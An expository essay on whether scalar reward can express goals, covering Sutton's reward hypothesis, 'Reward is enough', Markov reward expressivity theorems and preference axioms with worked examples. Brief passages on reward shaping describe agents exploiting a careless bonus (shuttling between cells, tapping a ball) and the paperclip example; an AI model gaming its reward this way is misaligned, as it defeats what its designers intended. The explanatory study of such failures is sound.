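# Whether reward oversimplifies behaviour, and what modelling agents by their goals would change

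## Reward, goals and the claim that one reduces to the other

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to act well over a sequence of steps. The agent may be a program, a robot or a researcher's model of an animal. After each step it receives a number, the reward, and acting well means behaving in the way that brings the largest total reward on average. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed in 2004 that this definition covers everything people mean by a goal. Critics answer that one number per step is too simple a description of what agents are trying to achieve, and some of them would rather start from goals and treat reward as a tool.

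### An agent in a corridor

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, Murphy (2025) works through an example small enough to check by hand. A corridor has five cells, numbered here from 1 to 5. The agent starts in one of the three middle cells and can step forward (towards cell 5) or back (towards cell 1). The episode ends when the agent enters either end cell. Entering cell 5 brings a reward of 1, and every other step brings 0.

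The agent's cell is its state, meaning the information about the present situation that settles what can happen next. The rule that assigns a number to each step is the reward function. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state: "always step forward" is one policy and "toss a coin" is another. To compare them, reinforcement learning adds up the rewards that follow from a moment t into a single quantity, the return:

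$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from cell 3 to cell 5 receives 0 and then 1, so its return is 0.9. Starting from cell 2 adds a step and lowers the return to 0.81. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected return from that state, meaning the average over chance outcomes. Starting from cell 3, "always step forward" has a value of 0.9 and the coin-tossing policy a value of about 0.38, partly because the coin-tosser ends up in cell 1 half the time. An optimal policy has at least as high a value as any other policy in every state.

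The discount factor can change an agent's behaviour even when the reward function stays the same. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the agent has a reason to step forward in cell 4 but no reason to prefer either direction in cells 2 and 3. With γ = 1, an agent in cell 3 can step back, turn round and still collect the full 1, so it has no reason to hurry. With γ = 0.9, the detour is worth 0.729 and the direct route 0.9, so the agent takes the direct route, although the reward function includes nothing for speed. Murphy notes that the designer has to choose the discount, like the reward, to fit the desired behaviour. The discount also keeps the total reward finite when an interaction never ends, and one can read it as a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction stops at the next step.

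### Sutton's hypothesis and "reward is enough"

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ..." maximising the expected total of one received number. It is not obvious what "well" means here. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) analyse the wording and settle on a comparison of rankings. A goal ranks policies from better to worse, and a reward function with a discount ranks them by expected return. The reward captures the goal if the two rankings agree.

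The claim was attractive partly because so much would follow from it. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Bowling and colleagues point out that if this definition and Sutton's hypothesis both hold, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. Sutton had already suggested something similar in 1992, when he described reinforcement learning as "in a sense the whole AI problem in a microcosm". McGill University's lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) open with that remark.

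The hypothesis was also attractive for a practical reason. A reward-maximising algorithm works the same way whatever the reward stands for, so a researcher can change the task by changing the numbers and keep the method. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the hypothesis among the assumptions they want the field to handle with more care, but they still credit it with starting the research programme behind many of the field's most celebrated results.

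In *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh et al., 2021), Sutton and three colleagues at the AI company DeepMind hypothesise that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This is a different claim from the reward hypothesis, though people often take it for a stronger version, and a footnote in the paper cautions against confusing the two. Under the reward hypothesis, any goal can be expressed as a reward. *Reward is enough* proposes that an agent that maximises even one simple reward well, in a rich enough world, will need perception, memory, language and other abilities to do so.

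Silver and colleagues' running example is a squirrel whose only aim is to be less hungry. It needs perception to pick out good nuts, motor control to collect them, memory to find its caches again and some social skill to bluff other squirrels about where the caches are. The choice of reward may hardly matter. Silver and colleagues imagine that an agent given a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects could learn about tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a pebble-collecting company.

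This idea is appealing as theory for two reasons. It offers a reason why an ability exists (an animal that can tell crocodiles from logs is less likely to be eaten), whereas a separate objective for each ability only describes what the ability does. It also removes the problem of fitting separately built abilities together. The best example from Silver and colleagues is Go. Earlier researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the results. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned all of these as parts of one style of play from a single reward, which was 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. This is evidence for the idea, but it comes from a board game with an unambiguous score. Silver and colleagues describe their examples as far narrower than the natural world, and they offer no guarantee about how much experience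 such learning would need.

One can hold either hypothesis without the other. It may be that some goals cannot be expressed as a reward, yet learning to collect pebbles would still produce every ability worth having. Or perhaps every goal can be expressed as a reward, but no feasible learner will make much progress on most of them.

### Two senses of "goal"

Murphy remarks that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. In the narrow sense, a goal is a target state, or set of states, that the agent should reach. "Be in cell 5" is a goal of this kind, and it is trivial to turn into a reward of 1 when the current state is the target and 0 otherwise. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, researchers also train single policies that accept any such target as an input.

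In the broad sense, a goal is a preference ordering over histories, where a history is the full sequence of observations and actions so far. Since the world and the agent may both behave randomly, Bowling and colleagues extend the ordering to probability distributions over histories. A goal can then be more than a place in the corridor. Someone might want the agent to reach cell 5 only after visiting cell 2, or to reach it without ever turning back, or might prefer a certain late arrival to a gamble on an early one. These preferences are defined without reference to any particular environment, which then limits which histories can occur.

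Some earlier work ranked policies directly. Bowling and colleagues rank histories instead, because if a goal is just a favoured policy, pursuing it means carrying out that policy, which leaves an intelligent agent little to compute.

Arguments in this area often switch between the broad and narrow senses of "goal". Suppose a critic shows that some ordering over histories has no matching reward, and concludes that agents should have goals, meaning target states, in place of rewards. The proof is about goals in the broad sense, but target states are goals in the narrow sense, which are among the easiest to write as a reward. Using target states might still be a good idea, because they can be easier to learn from or to reuse, but the proof doesn't support it. The same mistake in reverse is to treat the fact that every target state has a reward as evidence that every purpose has one.

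Goals of either kind can also nest. *Reward is enough* describes a single overall reward with subgoals beneath it, such as foraging and fleeing. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) distinguishes a terminal goal, which operates across generations in the standard evolutionary picture, from instrumental goals within a lifetime, such as a bacterium's regulation of its temperature and acidity. A claim about "the agent's goal" therefore needs to specify the level of the goal as well as the sense of the word.

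### What "oversimplifies" might mean

The claim that reward oversimplifies behaviour combines at least three criticisms, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One complaint is that some aims cannot be expressed as a reward. Once the terms are defined, this is mostly a mathematical question, and the answer depends heavily on whether the reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current step and not on the earlier history. In the corridor, suppose that arriving in cell 5 should count only after a visit to cell 2. The final step from cell 4 is the same whether or not the agent has visited cell 2, so a reward based on that step alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Murphy gives a less artificial example from Minecraft, where a single frame may not show whether the player has completed the instruction to shear a sheep for wool. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward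 Hypothesis is False*, claim to prove that three natural classes of task cannot be expressed by any scalar Markov reward, where "scalar" means a single number rather than a list. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan worry that values such as happiness and justice may not be comparable, whereas a reward forces a comparison between every pair of outcomes. The next section covers the theorems on which aims a reward can express.

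Another objection is that a reward can fit behaviour without explaining it. If an agent walks forward along the corridor, its behaviour fits a reward for reaching the far end, for each forward step or for distance from cell 1. Glukhov (2022) argues that reward maximisation does not explain knowledge, perception, language and the other abilities that *Reward is enough* lists. He traces the idea of reward maximisation to the economists' picture of a purely self-interested human and to radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain behaviour without referring to inner states. Silver and colleagues answer the comparison with behaviourism by saying that a reinforcement learning agent can build and use internal state. They also accept that, in principle, a suitably chosen reward could encode any behaviour, but insist that their hypothesis claims much more than that.

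If an observer may choose the reward after seeing the behaviour, any behaviour can be said to maximise reward. Explaining behaviour as reward maximisation is therefore informative only when the reward can be identified independently, as with the squirrel's food intake or the score of a game. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) runs into the same problem. It praises the definition of intelligence as reward maximisation for its simplicity and considers answering objections by placing the reward inside the agent, but finds that internal rewards are not testable.

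The remaining complaint is that reward is the wrong thing to build an agent or a theory around, regardless of what it can express. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023) argues that weighing conflicting objectives is a critical part of intelligence and that a single number handles it badly. It objects to the approach even if it could produce artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the breadth of human ability. Some readers accused the paper of attacking a straw man, since the reward-is-enough hypothesis as worded never mentions scalars. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* correctly replies that Silver and colleagues define reward as a scalar in their formal section.

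Rewards can also be misspecified. Murphy repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an agent that is rewarded for every paperclip it makes and turns the whole world into a paperclip factory because the user forgot to forbid it. This happens because people are bad at writing down what they want as a reward, not because the paperclip reward can't be expressed. Whether they would do better in another form is a separate question, and Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask only that the field stay open to other languages for goals, including logical ones. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), discussed in a later section, applies the linguist's distinction between the form of an expression and its meaning to such languages.

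### Three roles for one number

Reward also has more than one use, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people who have different uses in mind. One use is to state a task. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, illustrate this with Alice, a designer who wants something done, and Bob, a learning agent who is to do it. Alice uses the reward to tell Bob what she wants, and the test of the reward is whether it expresses that correctly. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more of the world than the agent can and computes the reward from her own observations.

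Reward can also be a training signal, judged by whether the agent learns from it. A reward given only in the last cell defines the task clearly, but in a corridor a thousand cells long, an agent moving at random would almost never reach it and so would have almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add further rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. Suppose the designer of the five-cell corridor adds 0.1 for each forward step and sets γ to 0.99. An agent in cell 3 can now walk to the end for a return of about 1.2, or shuttle between cells 3 and 4 for ever, collecting 0.1 on every other step, for a return of about 5.0. Because shuttling has the higher return, the agent will learn to do that instead of finishing. Murphy describes the same failure in a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to tap it over and over.

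There is a known repair. Assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for every move from s to a next state s′ add

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. If the potential is 0.1 times the cell number, and 0 in the end cells, the agent gains about 0.1 by stepping from cell 3 to cell 4 and loses slightly more by stepping back. Along any route the intermediate terms cancel, and the added payments sum to minus the potential of the starting cell. That amount is the same for every policy, so the best policy does not change. The agent now trains on different numbers from the ones that state the task, with no harm done. Murphy also covers exploration bonuses, which pay the agent for trying actions it has rarely tried, and here the training signal may have nothing to do with what the designer finally wants.

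The last role of a reward is to describe what an agent wants. Nobody set the squirrel a task, so when Silver and colleagues treat its behaviour as maximising satiation, they are proposing a model of the animal, to be judged by how well it predicts and explains what squirrels do. The task, the training signal and the description can differ greatly even in a system as small as the shuttling agent. Its task was to reach cell 5, its training signal added a careless bonus to that task, and an observer who saw only its behaviour after training would probably describe an agent that likes to be near cell 4.

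One objection to reward is that human choices depart systematically from the rational preferences that expected-reward models are based on, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is distinct from the behaviour that results from pursuing it, so a person who chooses erratically may still have a goal that a reward can state. This seems right as a defence of using reward to state tasks, but it is much less help to a psychologist who wants a reward function to predict what the person will do.

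## Which goals a reward function can express

A designer who uses reward to specify a task needs to know which tasks reward can express. Abel and colleagues turned this into a mathematical question about a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Bob's environment has finitely many states and actions, known transition probabilities, a starting state and a discount factor. Alice can choose only the reward, which must be Markov, so it can't depend on what Bob did earlier.

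### Three ways to define a task

Abel and colleagues want a task definition that can rank failures as well as identify the best behaviour. They find the usual definitions, which name a goal state or an optimal policy, too coarse for this. In their example, a small grid from a well-known textbook, one cell is the goal and another is a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but it doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than never leaving the start.

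In their simplest proposal, Alice divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable, and a reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy has a higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable one. A stricter version also requires the acceptable policies to have equal value. Alice can instead give a partial ordering of policies, with some excellent, some tolerable and some terrible, and may leave some pairs unranked. Or she can order trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, and the preferred trajectories must then have higher returns. An ordering of trajectories can include a fallback, such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a nearer landmark within twenty.

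It is easy to write a reward that makes one chosen policy optimal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that the reward can be +1 for each action the policy prescribes and −1 for any other, though a later section discusses how much such a reward explains. Expressing a whole ranking is harder. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each of their three kinds of task, some environment has a task that no Markov reward expresses.

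*The syntax and semantics of goals* informally restates this result too strongly, implying that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no reward can express. In a world with one state and two actions, a reward can favour either action or make them tie, so every possible set of acceptable policies can be expressed.

### Why two good policies can't both win

One small example proves the theorem for all three kinds of task. Suppose the world alternates between two states, Left and Right, whatever the agent does. The agent starts in Left and chooses action a or b in each state. A policy that depends only on the current state can be written as two letters, so "ab" means a in Left and b in Right. Alice wants Bob to act differently in the two states, so ab and ba are good policies, and aa and bb are bad.

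Write $x_a$ and $x_b$ for the rewards of the two actions in Left, and $y_a$ and $y_b$ for their rewards in Right. Bob is in Left at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so his reward there counts with a total weight of 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ²). His reward in Right always comes one step later and counts γ times as much. The values of the good policies are

$$V(ab) = \frac{x_a + \gamma y_b}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad V(ba) = \frac{x_b + \gamma y_a}{1-\gamma^2}$$

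and those of the bad policies are

$$V(aa) = \frac{x_a + \gamma y_a}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad V(bb) = \frac{x_b + \gamma y_b}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

Adding up each pair gives the same four rewards with the same weights:

$$V(ab) + V(ba) = V(aa) + V(bb).$$

If both good policies were better than both bad ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can express the task, whatever the discount factor.

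Suppose γ is 0.9 and Alice gives a reward of 1 for a in Left, 1 for b in Right and 0 otherwise. Then ab is worth 10, as she hoped, while aa is worth about 5.3 and bb about 4.7. But ba, which she likes just as much as ab, is worth 0.

The same equation shows why an acceptable set is harder to express in the stricter version, where all the good policies must tie. Suppose only bb is bad. If aa, ab and ba tie, then by the equation, bb must tie with them too. If the good policies may differ in value, Alice can give a reward of 1 for every a, so that aa has a value of 10, ab about 5.3, ba about 4.7 and bb 0.

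This kind of counterexample is known as entailment, because the values of some policies entail something about the values of others. It also arises outside artificial puzzles, as in Abel and colleagues' task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Four policies are good (always left, always right, always up, always down) and every mixture of them is bad. Whether stepping left from a cell is good depends on what the agent does in the other cells, but a reward for that one step can't reflect those other choices.

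Adding Bob's previous action to the state, alongside Left or Right, solves the problem. The reward can then be 1 whenever the new action differs from the previous one and 0 otherwise, including on the first step. This reward depends only on the current state and action, so it is Markov in the enlarged state. With γ = 0.9, the policies ab and ba both have a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, while aa and bb have a return of 0. The enlarged state also makes new policies available, since Bob can now choose his action based on the previous one. But only the sequences a, b, a, b… and b, a, b, a… have a return of 9, and ab and ba already produce them. The memory is therefore needed only to define the reward, since Bob can act well without it.

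This technique is called state augmentation. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, resolve the entailment example with a simple procedure for constructing states. In the five-cell corridor, where arriving in cell 5 should count only after a visit to cell 2, the state needs only one extra yes-or-no fact, whether the agent has been in cell 2. For longer tasks, the same job can be done by a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that tracks progress through the task. *FORM* (2025) describes the machine's state as an external memory for the reward.

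Augmenting the state doesn't refute the theorem, because Alice has to work with the environment she is given. Abel and colleagues anticipated the objection that their negative results all come from the Markov restriction. They agree, but reply that once the states and actions are given, rewards defined on those states are the natural ones to study. How damaging the theorem is therefore depends on whether one treats the state as part of the problem or as something the designer chooses.

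### Checking whether a reward exists

Alice doesn't have to find such obstacles by hand. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm for each kind of task that finds a suitable reward if there is one and reports failure if there isn't. The algorithms rest on the fact that, for a fixed policy π, the environment settles how often each combination of state and action will occur. Counting later occurrences for less gives

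$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

and the value of the policy is the sum of ρ(s,a) × R(s,a) over all states and actions. The requirement that one policy beat another is then a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find numbers that satisfy a whole list of such inequalities, or show that none do.

The list could be very long, because ten states with three actions each allow 59,049 policies. For a set of acceptable policies, however, the algorithm compares the good ones only with the "fringe", the bad policies that differ from a good one in exactly one state. With two good policies, there are at most 40 of these. This is enough because one can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever making it worse. If every good policy is better than every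 fringe policy, the optimal policy must be good, and any such sequence of changes from a bad policy to the optimal one must include a fringe policy. So each bad policy is no better than some fringe policy, and is therefore worse than all the good ones.

For the same reason, Alice couldn't make the Left–Right task expressible by changing the transitions. The policies ab and ba choose different actions in both states, so changing ab into ba one action at a time always produces aa or bb along the way.

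All three algorithms run in polynomial time, so their running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the input. The input can be huge, since an ordering may include every policy. The polynomial-time result also requires that rewards can take any value. If Alice can use only 0 and 1, for instance, the problem for orderings of policies becomes NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

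Alice also needs to know which environment Bob will face. Abel and colleagues describe two worlds, each with two states and two actions. In one world, action *a* keeps the agent where it is and action *b* moves it to the other state. In the other world, these effects are swapped. The task is to take *a* in the first state and *b* in the second, which makes the agent settle in the first state in one world and in the second state in the other. A reward for being in a state can express the task in either world, but no single reward of that kind works in both. The proof covers only rewards that ignore the action, and rewarding the right actions would solve the problem in this example. Abel and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that similar cases exist for richer rewards.

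To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting. Most of the environments had four states, three actions and a random transition function, and most of the sets contained two policies. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets. More sets could be expressed when the good policies were allowed to differ in value, and fewer when the sets were larger or the policies in them were less alike. This supports the explanation by entailment, since very different good policies have more bad mixtures between them. The results are little evidence of how often real designers run into the problem, because people don't choose tasks by drawing policies at random. Abel and colleagues also caution that the trends may be specific to their environments.

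Their other experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward the algorithm constructed. On the grid with the fire, the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies are extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they choose a move that can't end in it and rely on slipping to make progress. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return of each action in each state, quickly found one of these policies with the constructed reward. With the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. This confirms that the constructed reward expresses what Alice intended, but she had to know the good policies and the transition probabilities before she could compute it, which left little for the agent to discover.

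### Preferences about states the agent never reaches

Abel and colleagues' other counterexample, the steady-state type, is weaker. Change the Left–Right world so that taking b in Left keeps the agent in Left for ever. Alice now accepts only the policy ba. Bob starts in Left, takes b and never sees Right, so his policy there makes no difference. The policy bb produces the same experience as ba and has the same value under every reward, so Alice can't make ba strictly better.

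Bowling and colleagues do not accept this as a failure of reward. In their framework, a preference between two policies must follow from a preference between the histories they produce. Since ba and bb produce the same histories, nobody can have a reason to prefer one to the other. Pitis had already adopted an axiom to the same effect in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which he calls the irrelevance of unrealizable actions.

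This is mostly convincing, although Alice's preference isn't obviously foolish. An employer may care how a night guard would respond to a fire even if no fire ever breaks out. But such an employer presumably thinks a fire is possible. Alice's problem arose because her model ruled out the situation she cared about, and she can fix it by giving Right a small probability of being the starting state. A reward of +1 for the prescribed actions and −1 for the others then makes ba strictly better than bb. Abel and colleagues note that the entailment example, by contrast, remains inexpressible even if the good policies have to be better from every state.

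### From preferences over histories to rewards

Bowling and colleagues ask what conditions a goal must meet for a Markov reward to express it. They define goals broadly, as preferences over distributions of finite histories. In a given environment, one policy is better than another if, from some length onwards, the histories it produces are always preferred. This definition covers goals with a deadline and goals that go on indefinitely.

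They first require the four axioms that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. For any distributions of histories A, B and C:

- Completeness: Alice prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this stays true when Alice mixes each of them with C in the same proportion.
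- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Reasonable people reject some of these axioms, and the next section covers goals that violate completeness, independence or continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), for example, develops an axiomatic theory of lexicographic goals, in which one objective takes absolute priority over another.

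Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u that assigns a number to each history, such that better distributions over histories always have higher average utility. These numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. But reinforcement learning needs a number for each step, and splitting u into per-step rewards requires a further axiom.

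Let t be a single step, meaning one observation and one action, and let t·A be the result of putting t in front of every history in A. Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that for each step t there is a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

$$\frac{1}{\gamma(t)+1}(t\cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{\gamma(t)+1}B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{\gamma(t)+1}(t\cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{\gamma(t)+1}A$$

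where ∼ means that Alice is indifferent. The formula is easiest to read when γ(t) = 1. A fair coin will then decide whether the agent gets A or B, and t has to go in front of one of them. Alice must not mind which one it delays, even if she much prefers A to B. For other values of γ(t), replacing the indifference with an equation between utilities and rearranging gives

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

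So putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by γ(t), whatever the futures are.

The main theorem now needs only a couple of lines. Let B be the empty history and set its utility to 0. Define r(t) as the utility of the history that consists of t alone. The equation becomes, for any history h,

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Applying this repeatedly to a history of three steps gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), which is the return from the corridor example except that the discount can vary from step to step. The converse also holds, so a Markov reward with such a discount expresses a goal if and only if the goal satisfies all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm for recovering r and γ from the preferences.

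The Left–Right task fails the fifth axiom. After action a in Left, Alice prefers b to a in Right, but after action b in Left, she prefers a to b in Right. By the equation for differences, the first step can shrink or close the gap between two continuations but can't reverse it, because γ(t) is never negative.

Earlier work had come close to this theorem. Pitis asks whether a rational agent has to use a fixed discount. He imagines an agent walking along a cliff for ever on a high, middle or low path, able to jump down a level but not to climb back. He assigns a value of 50 to staying high, 0 to staying in the middle and 100 to staying low, and he also assigns values to four routes that change levels. No model with these three states and a fixed discount fits all seven values. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the other five routes give staying high a value of −30 and staying in the middle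 −20, which reverses their order. Pitis adds three axioms to the classical four and derives a discount that depends on the state and action. This discount can sometimes exceed 1, as long as the distant future eventually counts for little.

The standard model does better with optimal policies. Pitis proves that if preferences satisfy his axioms and have an optimal policy, then for any fixed discount below 1 there is a reward that gives the right optimal policy and the right optimal values. Mistakes like the one on the cliff affect only the ranking of suboptimal policies. He thinks these mistakes could still matter, because a general-purpose agent may never find the best policy and will have to choose among inferior ones.

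Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use an axiom that is easier to judge by intuition, memorylessness, which requires that the past never change which of two futures from the same state Alice prefers. They prove that adding it to the four classical axioms makes two numbers per transition sufficient, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. Under the classical axioms alone, every trajectory would need a separate number. Bowling and colleagues show that temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can exceed 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get a plain sum of rewards, in which every multiplier equals 1. Additivity implies that one can optimise each part of a trajectory independently of the rest.

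For some goals, only the final result matters, as in chess or tennis but not in gymnastics or figure skating. The utility of a trajectory from s to s′ is then φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ assigns a number to each state. This has almost the same form as the potential that designers add to a reward during training, but here it defines the goal itself. Goals in the narrow sense of target states fit this pattern, which helps explain why they are so easy to write as rewards.

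Bowling and colleagues' theorem does not fully account for Abel and colleagues' examples, because the two results set different standards. Abel and colleagues require a reward to rank policies correctly in one environment, while the five axioms constrain preferences over all histories, including ones that a given environment never produces. For example, the goal of reaching cell 5 after a visit to cell 2 violates the fifth axiom. But if the agent always starts in cell 2, every route to cell 5 satisfies the condition, and an ordinary reward for reaching cell 5 works. A designer with a fixed environment may therefore be able to use an ordinary reward even for a goal that violates the axioms.

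### Rewards that depend on the whole history

Suppose Alice's preferences satisfy the four classical axioms but not the fifth. Bowling and colleagues remark that a reward still exists, as long as it may depend on everything that has happened. Pay the agent, for taking step t after history h, the resulting change in utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h).$$

Adding these rewards along a history cancels the intermediate terms and leaves the utility of the whole history, so maximising expected reward is the same as maximising expected utility. In the Left–Right task, u could be the number of times the agent has switched actions, and the formula would give a reward of 1 for each switch. Every goal that satisfies the four axioms has a reward of this kind.

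It is debatable whether this rescues the reward hypothesis or makes it trivial. In favour of a rescue, Sutton's wording mentions a received number but not the Markov property. The agent doesn't have to be able to work out the reward itself, since a designer who remembers the whole interaction could compute it and send it. The claim also isn't completely trivial, because it still excludes goals that break one of the four axioms. The reward is just a rewritten utility, which may seem suspicious, but *The syntax and semantics of goals* treats reward as a notation whose meaning is a preference ordering. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions have the same meaning if they produce the same ordering. On this view, we should expect the reward to be derived from the preferences.

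The opposing argument is that if reward can depend on the whole history, nothing specific to reinforcement learning remains in the hypothesis. If histories are assigned any numbers and distributions over them are ranked by their averages, the four axioms hold automatically. The hypothesis then amounts to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem with the utility divided across time steps. It also loses much of its practical appeal. With two observations and two actions, a Markov reward consists of four numbers, whereas there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories of 20 steps, and each could need its own number. An agent never meets the same history twice in one run, so it can't apply experience with one history to the next unless they share some structure. Markov rewards also suit dynamic programming, which many planning and learning algorithms use to compute values by working backwards from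 state to state. Bowling and colleagues call the hypothesis trivially true for rewards that depend on the whole history. They look for a fifth axiom because an agent or observer with limited resources might not be able to compute such a reward.

The second argument seems right about unlimited memory, but it is much weaker against rewards that need only a small part of the past. The reward in the Left–Right task needed only the previous action, and the one in the corridor needed only a single yes-or-no fact. These rewards are as easy to compute and learn from as ordinary ones, and excluding them would make the hypothesis false for uninteresting reasons. Asking how much of the history a goal's reward needs is more useful than asking whether the goal has a reward.

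Pitis answers this by treating two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences about what to do next. By construction, preferences over the resulting states no longer depend on the past. For the Left–Right task, with switches counted as above, each state consists of the current side and the previous action. Other goals need infinitely many states even in a finite world. For example, an agent that must return exactly as many tools as it borrowed, with no limit on the number, has to keep a running count. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) notes that standard reward machines can't do unlimited counting because their memory is finite, and extends them so that they can. A later section covers these languages for writing goals.

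Each yes-or-no fact added to memory can double the number of states, so twenty of them could turn the five-cell corridor into a problem with more than five million states. No amount of memory helps with a goal that breaks one of the four classical axioms, because then there is no utility function to divide into rewards.

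## Trade-offs, constraints and risk under a single number

Most tasks involve several aims at once. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that runs between an airport and a university and should balance safety, punctuality and energy use. The usual way to fit such a task into one reward is to score each aim and take a weighted sum of the scores. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if a rule for combining several rewards ranks every policy in an environment as some single Markov reward would, then a weighted sum of the original rewards gives the same ranking. The economist John Harsanyi had proved a similar result for groups, showing that under certain conditions a group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

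Maximising a weighted sum can rule out a compromise that the designer prefers. Suppose two passengers want the taxi at the same time. Driving one of them directly is worth 10 to that passenger and 0 to the other, while a shared detour is worth 4 to each. A designer who cares most about the worse-off passenger prefers the detour. But with positive weights w₁ and w₂, the detour scores 4(w₁ + w₂) and the better direct trip scores at least 5(w₁ + w₂), so the detour is never chosen. A defender of reward can answer that tossing a coin between the direct trips gives each passenger 5 on average, which beats the detour for both. The designer can reject the coin only if she cares about the outcome of each trip and not just the average, since every toss leaves one passenger with 0. The difference between averages and single runs also matters for constraints and risk.

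### Limits on an average

Instead of a weight, a designer may want a limit. In a constrained problem, the agent maximises the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a threshold. Such goals can break the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option never changes their order. Bowling and colleagues show this with an agent that chooses L or R twice:

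| History | Total r₁ | Total r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the average of r₁ while keeping the average of r₂ at 0 or above. Any option that meets this limit beats any option that doesn't. Option A is a fair coin toss between RL and RR. It averages 0.5 on r₁ and 0 on r₂, so it just meets the limit. Option B is LL for certain, which breaks the limit, so A is better than B. Mixing each option half and half with RR reverses this order. The mixture with A averages 0.25 on r₁ and 0.5 on r₂, while the mixture with B averages 0.5 on r₁ and 0 on r₂. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the one with B is better because its average r₁ is higher.

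An agent with this goal may abandon its own plans. Suppose a coin toss decides whether it gets RR or a choice between A and B. Before the toss, the best plan is to choose B. If the agent then gets the choice and applies the same goal again from that point, B breaks the limit and A is better.

Constraints can also violate continuity, which requires that when one option ranks between two others, some gamble between the better and the worse is exactly as good as the middle one. Bowling and colleagues' example mistakenly treats RR as breaking the limit, although its r₂ is 1, but the argument works with LL instead. A coin toss between LR and RR averages 0 on both rewards, so it ranks below A but above LL. Any gamble between A and LL that includes even the slightest chance of LL breaks the limit, which makes it worse than the coin toss. A for certain is better than the coin toss, so no gamble between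 A and LL is exactly as good as the coin toss.

If the defender replaces the limit with a penalty and maximises r₁ + λr₂, no value of λ makes A, the best option within the limit, the only best choice. With λ = 0.5, A and LL both score 0.5. If λ is any lower, the agent always prefers LL or RL, and if it is any higher, the agent always prefers RR.

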